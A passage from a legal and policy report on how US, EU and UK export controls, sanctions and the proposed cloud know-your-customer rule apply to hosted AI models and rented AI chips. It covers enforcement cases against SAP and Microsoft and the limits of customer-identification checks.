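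None of the opinions deals with AI. Renting chips to train a model fits the facts of the 2009 opinion quite well, since the customer brings the program and the provider supplies computing capacity. A hosted model is closer to the storefront in the 2014 opinion, because the provider supplies the program and the customer never receives it. On that reading, answering a prompt sent from abroad does not export the model.

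A language model's answer is harder to classify because it can contain technical information that the user never supplied. The server BIS described in 2014 returned the user's own data in processed form. If the information in the answer were controlled technology, the provider could cite the 2009 opinion and argue that the user receives the primary benefit. But BIS also wrote in 2009 that unpublished technology is subject to the EAR when a provider transmits it to a user. BIS was not asked which principle prevails when the provider's own program generates the technology.

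### The European and British definitions

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has applied since September 2021. Its definition of an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU and "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. The exporter can be whoever decides to transmit the material or make it available, so the European definition does not depend on who receives the primary benefit.

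A German manufacturer that stores controlled drawings in Frankfurt and lets its Brazilian office open them may therefore be exporting as soon as it grants access. In the United States, granting access that no one uses would not be a release. The EU regulation also has no express exclusion for encrypted data like the one in section 734.18.

The European wording is less clear about software that people can use but not download. It could mean that a provider makes the software available to foreign customers because they can run it, or that it makes only the results available because they never obtain the program. The regulation has no express rule for software as a service that would settle the question. The same ambiguity exists in Great Britain, which kept the EU's earlier 2009 regulation after leaving the Union, because that text also counts making software or technology available electronically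 as an export.

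## Rules that control services directly: sanctions, defence services and personal support

In 2009, BIS told the cloud company to watch two sets of rules, on support for weapons programmes and on sanctions. Both apply to services, as do the State Department's controls on military assistance. A provider can break any of these rules without transferring an item, so nobody has to decide whether a login or a prompt amounts to an export.

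### What Americans may not support

Section 744.6 of the EAR applies to "U.S. persons", which means American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence to support nuclear explosives or missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons in any country. In 2021 BIS extended the licence requirement to cover support for military-intelligence uses and users in China, Russia and several other countries.

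"Support" includes shipping foreign goods that the EAR would not otherwise cover. It also includes "performing any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit the forbidden activity. This is wider than the 2009 wording, which required direct assistance.

Suppose a data centre in Virginia rents chips to a Chinese military-intelligence unit that logs in from abroad. Under the 2009 opinion the data centre exports nothing, but under section 744.6 it needs a licence if it knows who the customer is. The same reasoning applies to a company that lets the unit send prompts to a hosted model. A provider cannot defend itself by ignoring obvious signs of who the customer is, but if it sees only a Singapore company with an ordinary business and a working credit card, it probably does not know enough to be liable.

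BIS can also tell US persons, individually or through a public rule, that a particular kind of support needs a licence. It did this in October 2022 for work on advanced chip plants in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop servicing customers there. A control on the engineers' own work could stop these maintenance visits, which an ordinary export control could not have done because the machines were already in China and many were not American.

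The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate Americans' activities only when they relate to listed subjects, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military or intelligence services. The list does not cover an ordinary Chinese company's use of an American model to write advertisements.

### Assistance with weapons

ITAR controls "defense services" as well as weapons and technical data. Section 120.32 defines the term mainly as assistance to foreign persons in the design, manufacture, repair, operation or use of a defence article, which is an item on the US Munitions List. The term also covers training foreign forces. The foreign person may be in the United States or abroad.

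Section 124.1 requires the State Department's approval for a defence service even if the American providing it uses only public information. An engineer who uses published textbooks to help a foreign air force repair a fighter's radar therefore needs an approved agreement. Although the textbooks can be exported freely, the government controls the engineer's help, which may be valuable to the air force because its own engineers could not apply the textbooks.

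The Justice Department enforced this rule against remote hacking in September 2021. Three former American intelligence and military personnel had worked as managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that broke into computers for that country's government. The department treated their work as providing defence services without a licence, among other offences. The three agreed to pay a total of $1,685,000 under a deferred-prosecution agreement.

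A hosted model that guided a foreign user through the repair of a missile's guidance unit could raise the same issue. The provider would arguably be furnishing assistance, even though the model's weights never left its servers. The counter-argument is that ITAR's procedures assume a known client, because the American company submits a proposed agreement to the State Department before the work starts. A provider could not do that for an automatic reply to a stranger. The definition of defence services is also tied to defence articles, so it does not cover most of what people ask a model to do.

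### How sanctions reach a service

Economic sanctions cover a much broader range of subjects. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President restrict transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

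Its Iran regulations cover services even when no goods or technology are transferred. Section 560.204 prohibits the export, sale or supply of "any goods, technology, or services" to Iran, either from the United States or by an American anywhere. Burns's warning about letting users in Iran run software on American servers is based on the word "services". The section also covers indirect supply through another country, if the supplier knows or has reason to know that the goods or services are intended specifically for Iran.

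OFAC can impose civil penalties under strict liability, so it need not prove that a company knew or should have known it was breaking the rules. Under IEEPA, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. The ban on indirect supply to Iran is a partial exception to strict liability, because it requires knowledge or reason to know.

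Strict liability applies to some export controls as well as to sanctions. BIS can impose civil penalties for an ordinary unlicensed export without proving knowledge. But its rules on forbidden end uses, including section 744.6, generally require proof of knowledge, and these are the EAR rules most likely to apply to a remote service.

### The American ban on cloud services for Russia

Executive Order 14071 of April 2022 lets the Treasury, in consultation with the State Department, name categories of services that Americans may not supply to people in Russia. OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024), signed on 12 June and effective three months later, names two categories. The first is IT consultancy and design, and the second is IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise management software and for design and manufacturing software. According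 to OFAC's *FAQ 1184*, the aim is to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems.

The ban covers a Russian factory that designs parts in an American program on an American server, even if the factory never installs the program. It applies to anyone located in Russia, so an individual engineer there cannot avoid it by subscribing in their own name. The list of banned services is narrow, however. It does not include cloud storage for holiday photographs, or a general-purpose AI model unless the provider supplies it as part of one of the named kinds of software.

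There are three exclusions. Americans may serve entities in Russia that an American owns or controls. They may help to wind down or sell a business there that Russians do not own or control. They may also provide services for software that the Commerce Department has authorised for export to Russia. For software outside the EAR, OFAC excludes the service if Commerce would authorise the export to Russia if the software were subject to the EAR.

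Because of this last exclusion, a Russian customer who may not receive a program on OFAC's list generally may not use it online either. BIS's 2014 opinion had treated receiving a program and using it online separately. OFAC linked them without changing the definition of "export". The ban was still part of the Russia sanctions in June 2026, when the Harvard Law Review essay on the Claude order cited it as an example of control over cloud services.

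### The European ban on hosted AI

The European Union has gone further. Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, its main regulation on trade with Russia, first covered accounting and management consulting in June 2022. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then added other professional services, including IT consultancy. On 18 December 2023 it added a ban on software for managing enterprises and for industrial design and manufacture, according to the European Commission's *Software* (2024). The Council later extended the ban to some banking and financial software.

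The prohibition on IT consultancy does not generally cover cloud services. But the European Commission's guidance on the article, *Provision of Services* (2026), says that the software ban applies to listed software "delivered in any form", including as SaaS. The ambiguity in the EU's dual-use regulation therefore does not matter for these programs.

Since 25 November 2025 Article 5n has also prohibited artificial intelligence services and high-performance computing. In its October 2025 text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2025) justified the addition by the contribution such services make to Russia's technological capabilities. The European Commission gives concrete examples:

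- letting a customer send prompts to a hosted language model through an API, or use hosted models for images, translation or programming
- providing a platform on which the customer trains a model, adapts one or runs its own
- renting out servers with AI chips, whether as virtual machines or as whole physical machines
- selling time on a supercomputer or a quantum computer

The EU explicitly prohibits both the rental of chips and the use of a hosted model. The guidance on the AI ban describes access to models on a provider's servers but does not mention customers who download the weights. A European company would have to check the software ban and the EU's ordinary export restrictions before sending weights to Russia.

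The ban covers the Russian government and entities established in Russia, but not natural persons there. It also covers a Russian company's foreign branch, because the branch has no separate legal personality. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is not covered unless the service would actually benefit the Russian parent. If the Singapore company in the earlier example had a Russian parent, a European provider could sell it access to a hosted model for its own customer support, but not for designing the parent's products. The provider might learn of the second use from the company's prompts, but not from its registration documents.

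Some exceptions apply automatically, while others, called derogations, require permission. National authorities may permit AI and computing services that are strictly necessary for Russian nationals to contribute to international open-source projects. Other grounds for a permit include humanitarian work, civil society, critical infrastructure and services for Russian entities that European or partner-country companies own or control. Authorities decide case by case, and a permit is valid only in the country that issued it. The European Commission notes that the regulation has no general authorisations like those in the American and British systems.

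The 2025 amendment also required prior permission for any other service to the Russian government, which was broad enough to include electricity and water for Russian embassies. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) exempted services that an embassy or consulate strictly needs to function. It also added managed security services to the banned list from 25 May 2026. A further package in July amended Regulation 833/2014 again, mainly targeting energy, military industry, trade and finance, according to Global Sanctions' *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026).

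### SAP's downloads and cloud accounts

A 2021 case against SAP, a German business-software company, shows how American agencies treat transfers and services when the same company supplies both. Some users in Iran downloaded software and updates from SAP's servers and those of a contractor headquartered in the United States. Most of the downloads went through front companies that had bought licences from SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. Other users in Iran logged in to services run by cloud companies that SAP had acquired in the United States.

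SAP disclosed the violations itself and settled with three agencies on 29 April 2021. The table draws on the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to SAP SE* (2021) and OFAC's enforcement release (2021).

| Agency | Conduct | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | More than 20,000 releases of software to users in Iran, and cloud access for about 2,360 Iranian users | January 2010 to September 2017 | No prosecution; SAP gave up $5.14 million in gains |
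| BIS | 24,634 downloads of software that customers install on their own premises | December 2009 to September 2019 | $3.29 million penalty and three internal audits |
| OFAC | 13 sales of software licences, 169 of maintenance and updates, and 8 of cloud subscriptions | June 2013 to January 2018 | $2,132,174, which SAP satisfied through its larger payments to the other two agencies |

BIS brought a single charge, for causing the export and reexport of software to Iran, and its order does not mention the cloud accounts. BIS gave no reason for leaving them out, but the omission fits its 2014 opinion. OFAC could address both the downloads and the subscriptions in one case under one prohibition.

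A service has no natural unit for counting violations. OFAC counted eight cloud sales, while the U.S. Department of Justice counted users. An agency penalising access to a hosted model would have to choose whether to count contracts, accounts or prompts. Because the maximum penalty applies to each violation, that choice could greatly change the total possible penalty.

The central weakness was that SAP did not identify the countries where customers downloaded its software. An internal audit reported this in 2006 and recommended tools to fix it. Audits in 2007, 2010 and 2014 found that gaps remained, and the Executive Board learned of the problem in 2010. SAP did not block downloads by location until July 2015, although its delivery contractor could already screen by IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet and usually reveals its country.

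Blocking helped only in part. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, some front companies evaded it by making their downloads appear to come from a country not under sanctions. Resellers' websites advertised their business ties with Iranian companies, and whistleblowers had complained about Iranian front companies since 2011. SAP confirmed the resellers' role only when it inspected them in late 2017. An IP filter would have exposed careless users in Iran, but finding the front companies required checking the customers.

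SAP also bought cloud companies despite knowing from its pre-purchase checks that they lacked adequate sanctions controls and that some had none. It let them operate independently and relied on a small American compliance team, without enough staff or authority, to coordinate them. SAP did not properly fix this until September 2017.

When SAP acted, it deactivated thousands of individual cloud users in Iran, which ended their access. For its installed software, it could block further downloads and support, but a customer who already had a working copy could presumably keep running it.

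### Knowing the customer and knowing the location

Microsoft's 2023 settlement mainly concerned who its customers were. Between July 2012 and April 2019, the company and its Irish and Russian subsidiaries committed 1,339 apparent violations by selling or activating software, or providing related services, for sanctioned people and places. OFAC (2023) settled for $2,980,265.86. BIS settled related export violations for $624,013 but credited $276,382 of that because of the OFAC settlement, so the combined total was about $3.3 million.

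Most violations involved blocked Russian parties or people in Crimea. Microsoft often sold through resellers and did not obtain complete information about the final customer. Its screening did not combine the names, addresses and tax numbers held in different databases. It missed companies that were not on the sanctions list but were owned by people who were, and it missed names in Cyrillic or Chinese script. In a number of cases, Microsoft did not promptly recheck existing customers after the list changed.

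Some employees of Microsoft Russia also evaded the screening deliberately. When it rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian company in the oil and gas industry, they arranged orders under a pseudonym. Location data would have helped little in this case, since a sanctioned company in Moscow and an unsanctioned one next door may look the same on a network.

Like SAP, Microsoft could act against continued use. It closed the sanctioned customers' accounts and deactivated their licence keys, so they could no longer activate the programs. The activation checks had run partly through servers in the United States, which also helps explain why OFAC treated them as services from the United States even when the customer had its own copy of the program.

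A smaller case later in 2023 concerned only users' locations. In November, daVinci Payments, an American company that manages prepaid reward cards, agreed to pay OFAC $206,213 after people redeemed cards 12,391 times while apparently in Iran, Syria, Cuba or Crimea. daVinci rejected people who entered an address in a sanctioned place but did not check where they were connecting from. OFAC had raised similar failures in earlier cases against the cryptocurrency companies BitPay and BitGo, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SAP Enforcement Action Underscores Importance of Ensuring Compliance Programs* (2021) points out.

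These cases suggest that OFAC treats IP screening as a minimum for an online business, and that a company that already collects the necessary data, or easily could, will struggle to explain why it did not use it. None of the cases makes IP screening a complete defence.

### Communication and informational materials

A complete ban on services would also cut ordinary people off from email and the web. OFAC partly avoids this by issuing general licences, which anyone who meets the terms can use without applying. On the day it announced the Russian software ban, OFAC (2024) issued General License 25D, which permits transactions related to telecommunications and certain internet-based communications. OFAC has a comparable licence for Iran, which it expanded in September 2022 to cover more kinds of online software and supporting cloud services.

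Messaging, email and social networking fit these licences easily, because people use them to communicate with one another. A chatbot is harder to classify because the user communicates with a program, and may be asking it to write a letter to a relative or to optimise a factory's production. In the Microsoft case, OFAC found that none of the software or services qualified for a general licence.

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and widened in 1994, also limits sanctions. It bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Examples listed in the amendment include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. The bar does not apply to material covered by the espionage laws or by certain export controls.

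OFAC reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist. Its Iran regulations exclude materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions". An American publisher may sell a finished novel to a reader in Tehran, but under that wording it cannot rely on the exemption to write one to order. A model's answer is closer to the commissioned novel because it does not exist until the user sends the prompt.

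Courts have taken a broad view of what counts as indirect regulation. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to prohibit business dealings with TikTok, including hosting services. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, in part because users share informational materials on TikTok and banning the services behind it would indirectly restrict those materials. A provider could similarly argue that a ban on access to a model regulates the flow of its answers. The government could reply that TikTok's users had already made their videos. The Harvard Law Review essay describes both a hosted model and its outputs as "arguably" informational materials. It gives this protection as one reason why sanctions law is an even shakier basis than the EAR for the order on the Claude models.

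### Whether sanctions suit services better

The claim that sanctions are the better tool for services is right about coverage. The EU explicitly banned access to hosted models, and OFAC used a general prohibition that expressly covers services to penalise SAP for its cloud subscriptions, so neither had to argue that a model's answer reveals its weights.

But sanctions require a target. Under IEEPA, the President has to declare an emergency, and OFAC then applies the restrictions to a country, a government or named parties. The Russia measures do not cover a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. To restrict services to that company under IEEPA, the government would have to sanction the company or its parent, or ban a category of services to a wider group that includes it. The government would then have to find each new front company.

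Sanctions fit less well when officials are worried about the product. If they believe that a new model is dangerous in the hands of any foreigner, they have no particular foreign party to sanction. The Harvard Law Review essay observes that OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the letter BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for stated transactions. OFAC can sanction a customer overnight, but that is a different power from telling a provider to withdraw one model.

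Enforcement has been slow. OFAC settled with SAP in 2021 over sales dating back to 2013, and with Microsoft in 2023 over sales dating back to 2012. Both companies came forward themselves, and the cases might have taken longer if they had not. The settlements were also small, at about 4 per cent of the $56 million legal maximum for SAP and less than 1 per cent of the $405 million maximum for Microsoft, mainly because OFAC gives credit for disclosure and judged neither case egregious.

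The delay counts only partly against sanctions, because export control can be just as slow and sanctions can also require permission in advance. BIS penalised SAP for the downloads on the same day that OFAC settled with the company. The EU requires prior permission for services to the Russian government, which resembles an export licence. For other customers, though, a provider usually decides alone whether it may supply the service, and officials learn of a mistake afterwards.

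Strict liability gives the provider a reason to be careful before then, and sometimes makes it too careful. Blocking every connection from a sanctioned country is cheaper than working out which users a general licence covers. As a result, the students and journalists whom OFAC meant to keep online may lose access, while a front company with an address and a rented server outside the country gets through.

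## Customer identification rules for cloud computing, 2021 to 2026

A front company can pass sanctions screening if its cloud provider checks only names and network addresses and never learns who owns the account. Between 2021 and 2024 the Commerce Department worked on a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, keep records and tell the government when one of those customers trained a large AI model. Banks call this kind of duty "know your customer", or KYC. Companies that complied would mostly have been free to sell to anyone. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but never brought it into force.

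### Two executive orders

The idea of requiring cloud providers to identify their customers began as a measure against hacking. Foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. If they rent through a foreign reseller that keeps no record of its customers' identities, investigators learn little by subpoenaing the American company.

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It relies on IEEPA, the statute behind most sanctions, and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dates from 2015. The order told Commerce to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It also authorised restrictions on accounts linked to hacking.

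Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. It had still not proposed a rule when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, in October 2023. Under Section 4.2 of that order, cloud providers would also have to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could assist hacking, and would have to make their foreign resellers check identities. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden tied the order to the same 2015 emergency.

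Because IEEPA covers services, Commerce did not have to show that renting out a computer is an export. It planned to put the rule outside the EAR, in a part of its regulations on communications technology. BIS's 2009 opinion could therefore have remained in effect, except that the rule would have required the provider to ask about nationality, which the opinion had excused it from doing.

### Who would have counted as a provider

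The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) defines an infrastructure as a service (IaaS) product as processing, storage, networking or another basic computing resource on which the customer can run software "that is not predefined". The definition covers free trials, virtual machines and whole physical servers. The preamble adds proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors.

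The duties would have applied to "U.S. persons" that offer such products, including American resellers. Commerce left out American companies' foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that Order 13984 did not extend to them. An American cloud company's branch in Singapore would have been covered, but a subsidiary incorporated there would not, unless it resold the parent's capacity and so became a foreign reseller.

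Under the customer identification rule, anyone located in the United States was also a "U.S. person". The Chinese engineer in the Texas laboratory would therefore have been an American customer, even though the deemed-export rule treated the same engineer as a foreign person.

### From sign-up to training report

Under the proposal, an American provider would need a written customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. If the Singapore company with a Chinese parent applied to rent AI chips, the provider would first have to establish whether the company and all its beneficial owners were U.S. persons. If they were, the rule would require nothing more.

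Under the proposed rule, reproduced online in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the provider would collect details about a customer company that include its name, main place of business, place of incorporation, the locations where it will use the service, payment method, email address and telephone number. Once the account was running, the provider would also record the IP addresses used to reach it, with dates and times. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome.

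The company would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own or control at least 25 per cent of it or exercise "substantial control" over it. The Chinese parent is a company, so it could not be a beneficial owner. If a founder in Shenzhen holds 40 per cent of the parent, the provider would record the founder. If six investors hold equal shares, none reaches 25 per cent, and the provider would have to work out who has substantial control. Commerce left that term undefined and asked commenters to help define it.

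The provider would then verify the customer's identity. It could use documents, such as a registry extract and a passport, other methods, or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. Its programme would have to include rules for when to refuse an unverified customer, when to allow restricted use while checks continued, and when to close the account. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

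If the founder's passport is genuine, the provider can open the account. It would record any Chinese ownership, but that would not be a reason to refuse.

In May the company books 50,000 chips for 60 days to train a model. Commerce intended to define reportable models in later notices, but Order 14110 had set a stopgap of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, for training on a large cluster at a single site. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the booking comes to

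50,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup>,

which is just over the line. Beyond what its meter shows, the provider would have to estimate how hard the chips were working and learn from the customer, or infer, that they were training a model.

A provider with "knowledge" of such a transaction, in the EAR's broad sense, would have 15 days to report it. The report would identify the company and its owners, estimate the number of computing operations, give the start and end dates and the type of chip, and describe how the company protected the finished weights from theft. Commerce could ask follow-up questions. The training would continue during this process because the provider would not need permission for it.

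If the company rented through a Malaysian reseller instead, the reseller would carry out the same checks and send its report to the American provider, which would pass it to Commerce. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct its faults would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Commerce would have had difficulty inspecting or fining a firm in Malaysia, so it made the American provider enforce the rules on the reseller.

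A provider could have obtained an exemption from the identification requirements by running an approved programme for detecting abuse, but the exemption would not have covered the training reports.

### Blocking a country or a customer

The proposal did contain one power to stop a service. Under "special measures", the Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using or reselling American cloud services for hacking. The Secretary could do the same for everyone in a foreign country where a significant number of people did so. To impose either measure, the Secretary would have to consult other departments and publish a written finding. The measure would lapse after a year unless renewed.

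The documents are inconsistent about when a measure takes effect. The preamble sets the date at 30 days after publication, while the regulatory text gives providers at least 180 days. A hacker can change servers in an afternoon, so even 30 days is a long delay.

Special measures also depended on hacking, so if the Singapore company trained a powerful model but attacked nobody, its own conduct would not give the Secretary grounds to impose them. Commerce could have recommended safeguards to the provider, or reviewed the transaction under its separate programme on technology supply chains, but the proposal gave it no general power to refuse a training run.

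### What became of the proposal

The comment period for the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. The law firm Akin expected a final rule to follow (*Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*). The rule was still on the regulatory agenda that December, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

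On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Order 14110. This removed the legal basis for the training reports and the express instruction to make foreign resellers check identities. His earlier Order 13984 remained in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated 24 March, extends the underlying emergency for a year, lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under it, and records the revocation of Order 14110. Commerce could therefore still require identity checks on direct customers. It might also be able to require them for some customers of resellers, since Order 13984 mentions people who sub-lease cloud services.

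As of December 2026 there is no final rule and no sign of a formal withdrawal. The rule is missing from the list of proposed, final and completed rulemakings in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). It is also missing from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary that includes long-term and withdrawn rules but covers only those affecting trade. These omissions are weak evidence of what officials intend, because the 2025 list still included another reporting rule stemming from Order 14110, this one for AI developers, months after the order's repeal.

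### The case for checking who rents the computers

Two early proposals, both made before the repeal, argued for KYC as a tool of AI policy. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) argued that the chip controls left a gap because companies that may not buy advanced chips can rent them. With KYC, they argued, governments could see who was training the most advanced models and restrict particular customers instead of whole countries. Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which governments would adjust over time.

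In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud providers, who would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers told regulators and cut off those who broke the rules. They thought providers could recognise large training runs from information they already had, without reading customers' data, but that more detailed verification needed further research. Both papers propose designs without reporting a trial.

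Market conditions make such a scheme easier to run. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the core group of American IaaS providers numbered about 25 and judged that four large ones dominated. A booking of 50,000 chips is also hard to make anonymously, because it would cost $144 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, and a supplier would normally meet the customer before agreeing to a contract of that size.

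Commerce's proposal was much broader because it had to both counter hacking and support oversight of large models. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so a rule against hacking has to cover nearly every foreign customer. Overseeing large models requires identifying only the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips. Much of the resistance to the rule was to the broad identification requirement meant to counter hacking.

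Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, came close to the opposite view in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They supported customer identification "despite its limitations", but wanted BIS to wait to require the training reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. Their condition makes sense if a foreign developer can avoid an American report by renting computing power in a country that does not require one.

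### Cost, privacy and evasion

Commerce estimated the cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, although Commerce conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. The figure may still be too low, because Commerce assumed that each firm opens 1,000 covered accounts a year and spends 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39, on each. At that rate, a provider that opened a million accounts would spend $39 million, although it would presumably automate most of the work. Commerce did not estimate the benefits because it lacked the data.

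Companies told Commerce that they already had measures against abuse and that the new ones would add undue expense. According to Akin, commenters also warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid the identity checks. Some wanted Commerce to drop the disclosure requirements, and others asked it to cover fewer products and providers. The warning about foreign clouds was more plausible because the rule excluded foreign subsidiaries, so a customer might avoid it by using an American provider's subsidiary abroad.

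Privacy was a concern from the first round of comments in 2021, when some companies asked how the checks would fit with European and Californian data-protection law. Commerce answered briefly that the information was either unprotected or exempt. The proposal limited access to the records to employees who needed them. But a provider would have to question American customers too in order to identify the foreign ones. A file of payment details and login times for every foreign customer would also attract the hackers the rule was aimed at.

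The hardest objection to answer is that determined people would lie. Some commenters said in 2021 that hackers were "savvy enough to avoid identity verification". Customers can use nominee shareholders, apply with stolen passports, or resell access informally. The front companies that bought SAP's software for users in Iran had hidden the real users in much the same way. Resellers make the problem worse because the American provider sees only the reseller's account. Commerce could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that information as confidential.

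### What banks' checks have achieved

American banks have run customer identification programmes since the early 2000s, and the 25 per cent ownership threshold also comes from banking rules. There is better evidence on how these checks fail at banks than on how much crime they prevent.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. Some of the invented customers had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. In 48 per cent of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity document at all. Firms in tax havens followed the international standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The experiment tested these firms, not banks, but a cloud provider checking the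 Singapore company would be relying on papers from firms like these.

The later results of these checks are also poor. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure rests on rough estimates of hidden sums, and it leaves out crimes that the checks deterred and cases that bank records helped to solve. Financial institutions also sent the US Treasury about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators can follow up.

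Identity checks on every small server would probably have similar results, producing many records, a few of them useful, without stopping determined criminals. There would be far fewer reports on large training runs, so officials could read them all. The weak point is that a provider's sales team will not want to lose a $144 million customer. Employees at Microsoft Russia used a pseudonym to get a sanctioned customer past the screening.

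### Companies that sell only prompts and answers

Under the proposal, a company that sells access to a hosted model would have had to identify its users only if its service counted as IaaS. Under the regulatory text, a service qualifies if the customer can run software that is not predefined. A customer who sends prompts uses a model that the provider has chosen and installed, so the better reading is that the rule would not have covered a company that sold only answers to prompts.

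One sentence in the preamble, however, extends the definition to "all service offerings" in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that somebody else controls. Taken literally, that would include a chatbot. In 2021 some commenters had asked for a broad definition and others for one that excluded software services, and Commerce did not expressly say which side it had taken. But only the regulatory text would have been binding, and the preamble's examples are network services, not applications.

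Model companies also sell more than answers, and some of their products come closer to the line.

| What the foreign customer buys | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips by the hour | Yes | The customer chooses and runs the software |
| A platform that runs the customer's own programs | Probably | The programs are not predefined, and the definition includes services that the provider partly manages |
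| Answers from a hosted model | Probably not | The provider supplies the model |
| A hosted model adapted to the customer's data | Unclear | This counts as training, but the customer supplies data and may run no software of its own |
| A hosted model with a workspace that runs the customer's code | Arguable | The code is not predefined, but the customer may not control the operating system or storage |

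The gap would have remained even if the American model company rented computers from a cloud provider. The provider's customer would be the model company, which is a U.S. person. The model company would not be a reseller, because it sells answers and not computing capacity. The Singapore company could send the model company a million prompts and train its own model on the replies using computers in another country, and neither American firm would have a duty under the proposal to identify the Singapore company or report the training.

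## Rented chips and model weights, October 2022 to summer 2026

A Chinese company that passed Commerce's proposed identity checks could still have rented the AI chips that BIS forbade it to buy. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker, then designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, and BIS restricted those too in October 2023. Both rules depended on where the chips went and who received them, so neither applied to a customer in Shanghai who used chips in Malaysia remotely.

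### Why the rental was lawful

*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), a note by the law firm Freshfields, traces the gap in controls on remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity does not count as any of these activities. A Malaysian company could therefore import American chips, keep them in its own building and sell time on them to a Chinese customer. Data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses on this basis.

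Buying the chips was much harder than renting them. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advanced chips need a licence for any destination outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country. The Singapore company with a Chinese parent therefore needed a licence to receive the chips in Singapore, but it could rent identical ones from a local data centre.

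Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, writes that Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. BIS has few tools to prevent this, because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. BIS could attach conditions to the export licences for chips in data centres abroad, much as it once limited remote use of exported computers. Tan notes that it had not historically placed such conditions on chips. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

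### How much computing power China rents

Journalists have documented individual deals. Tan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

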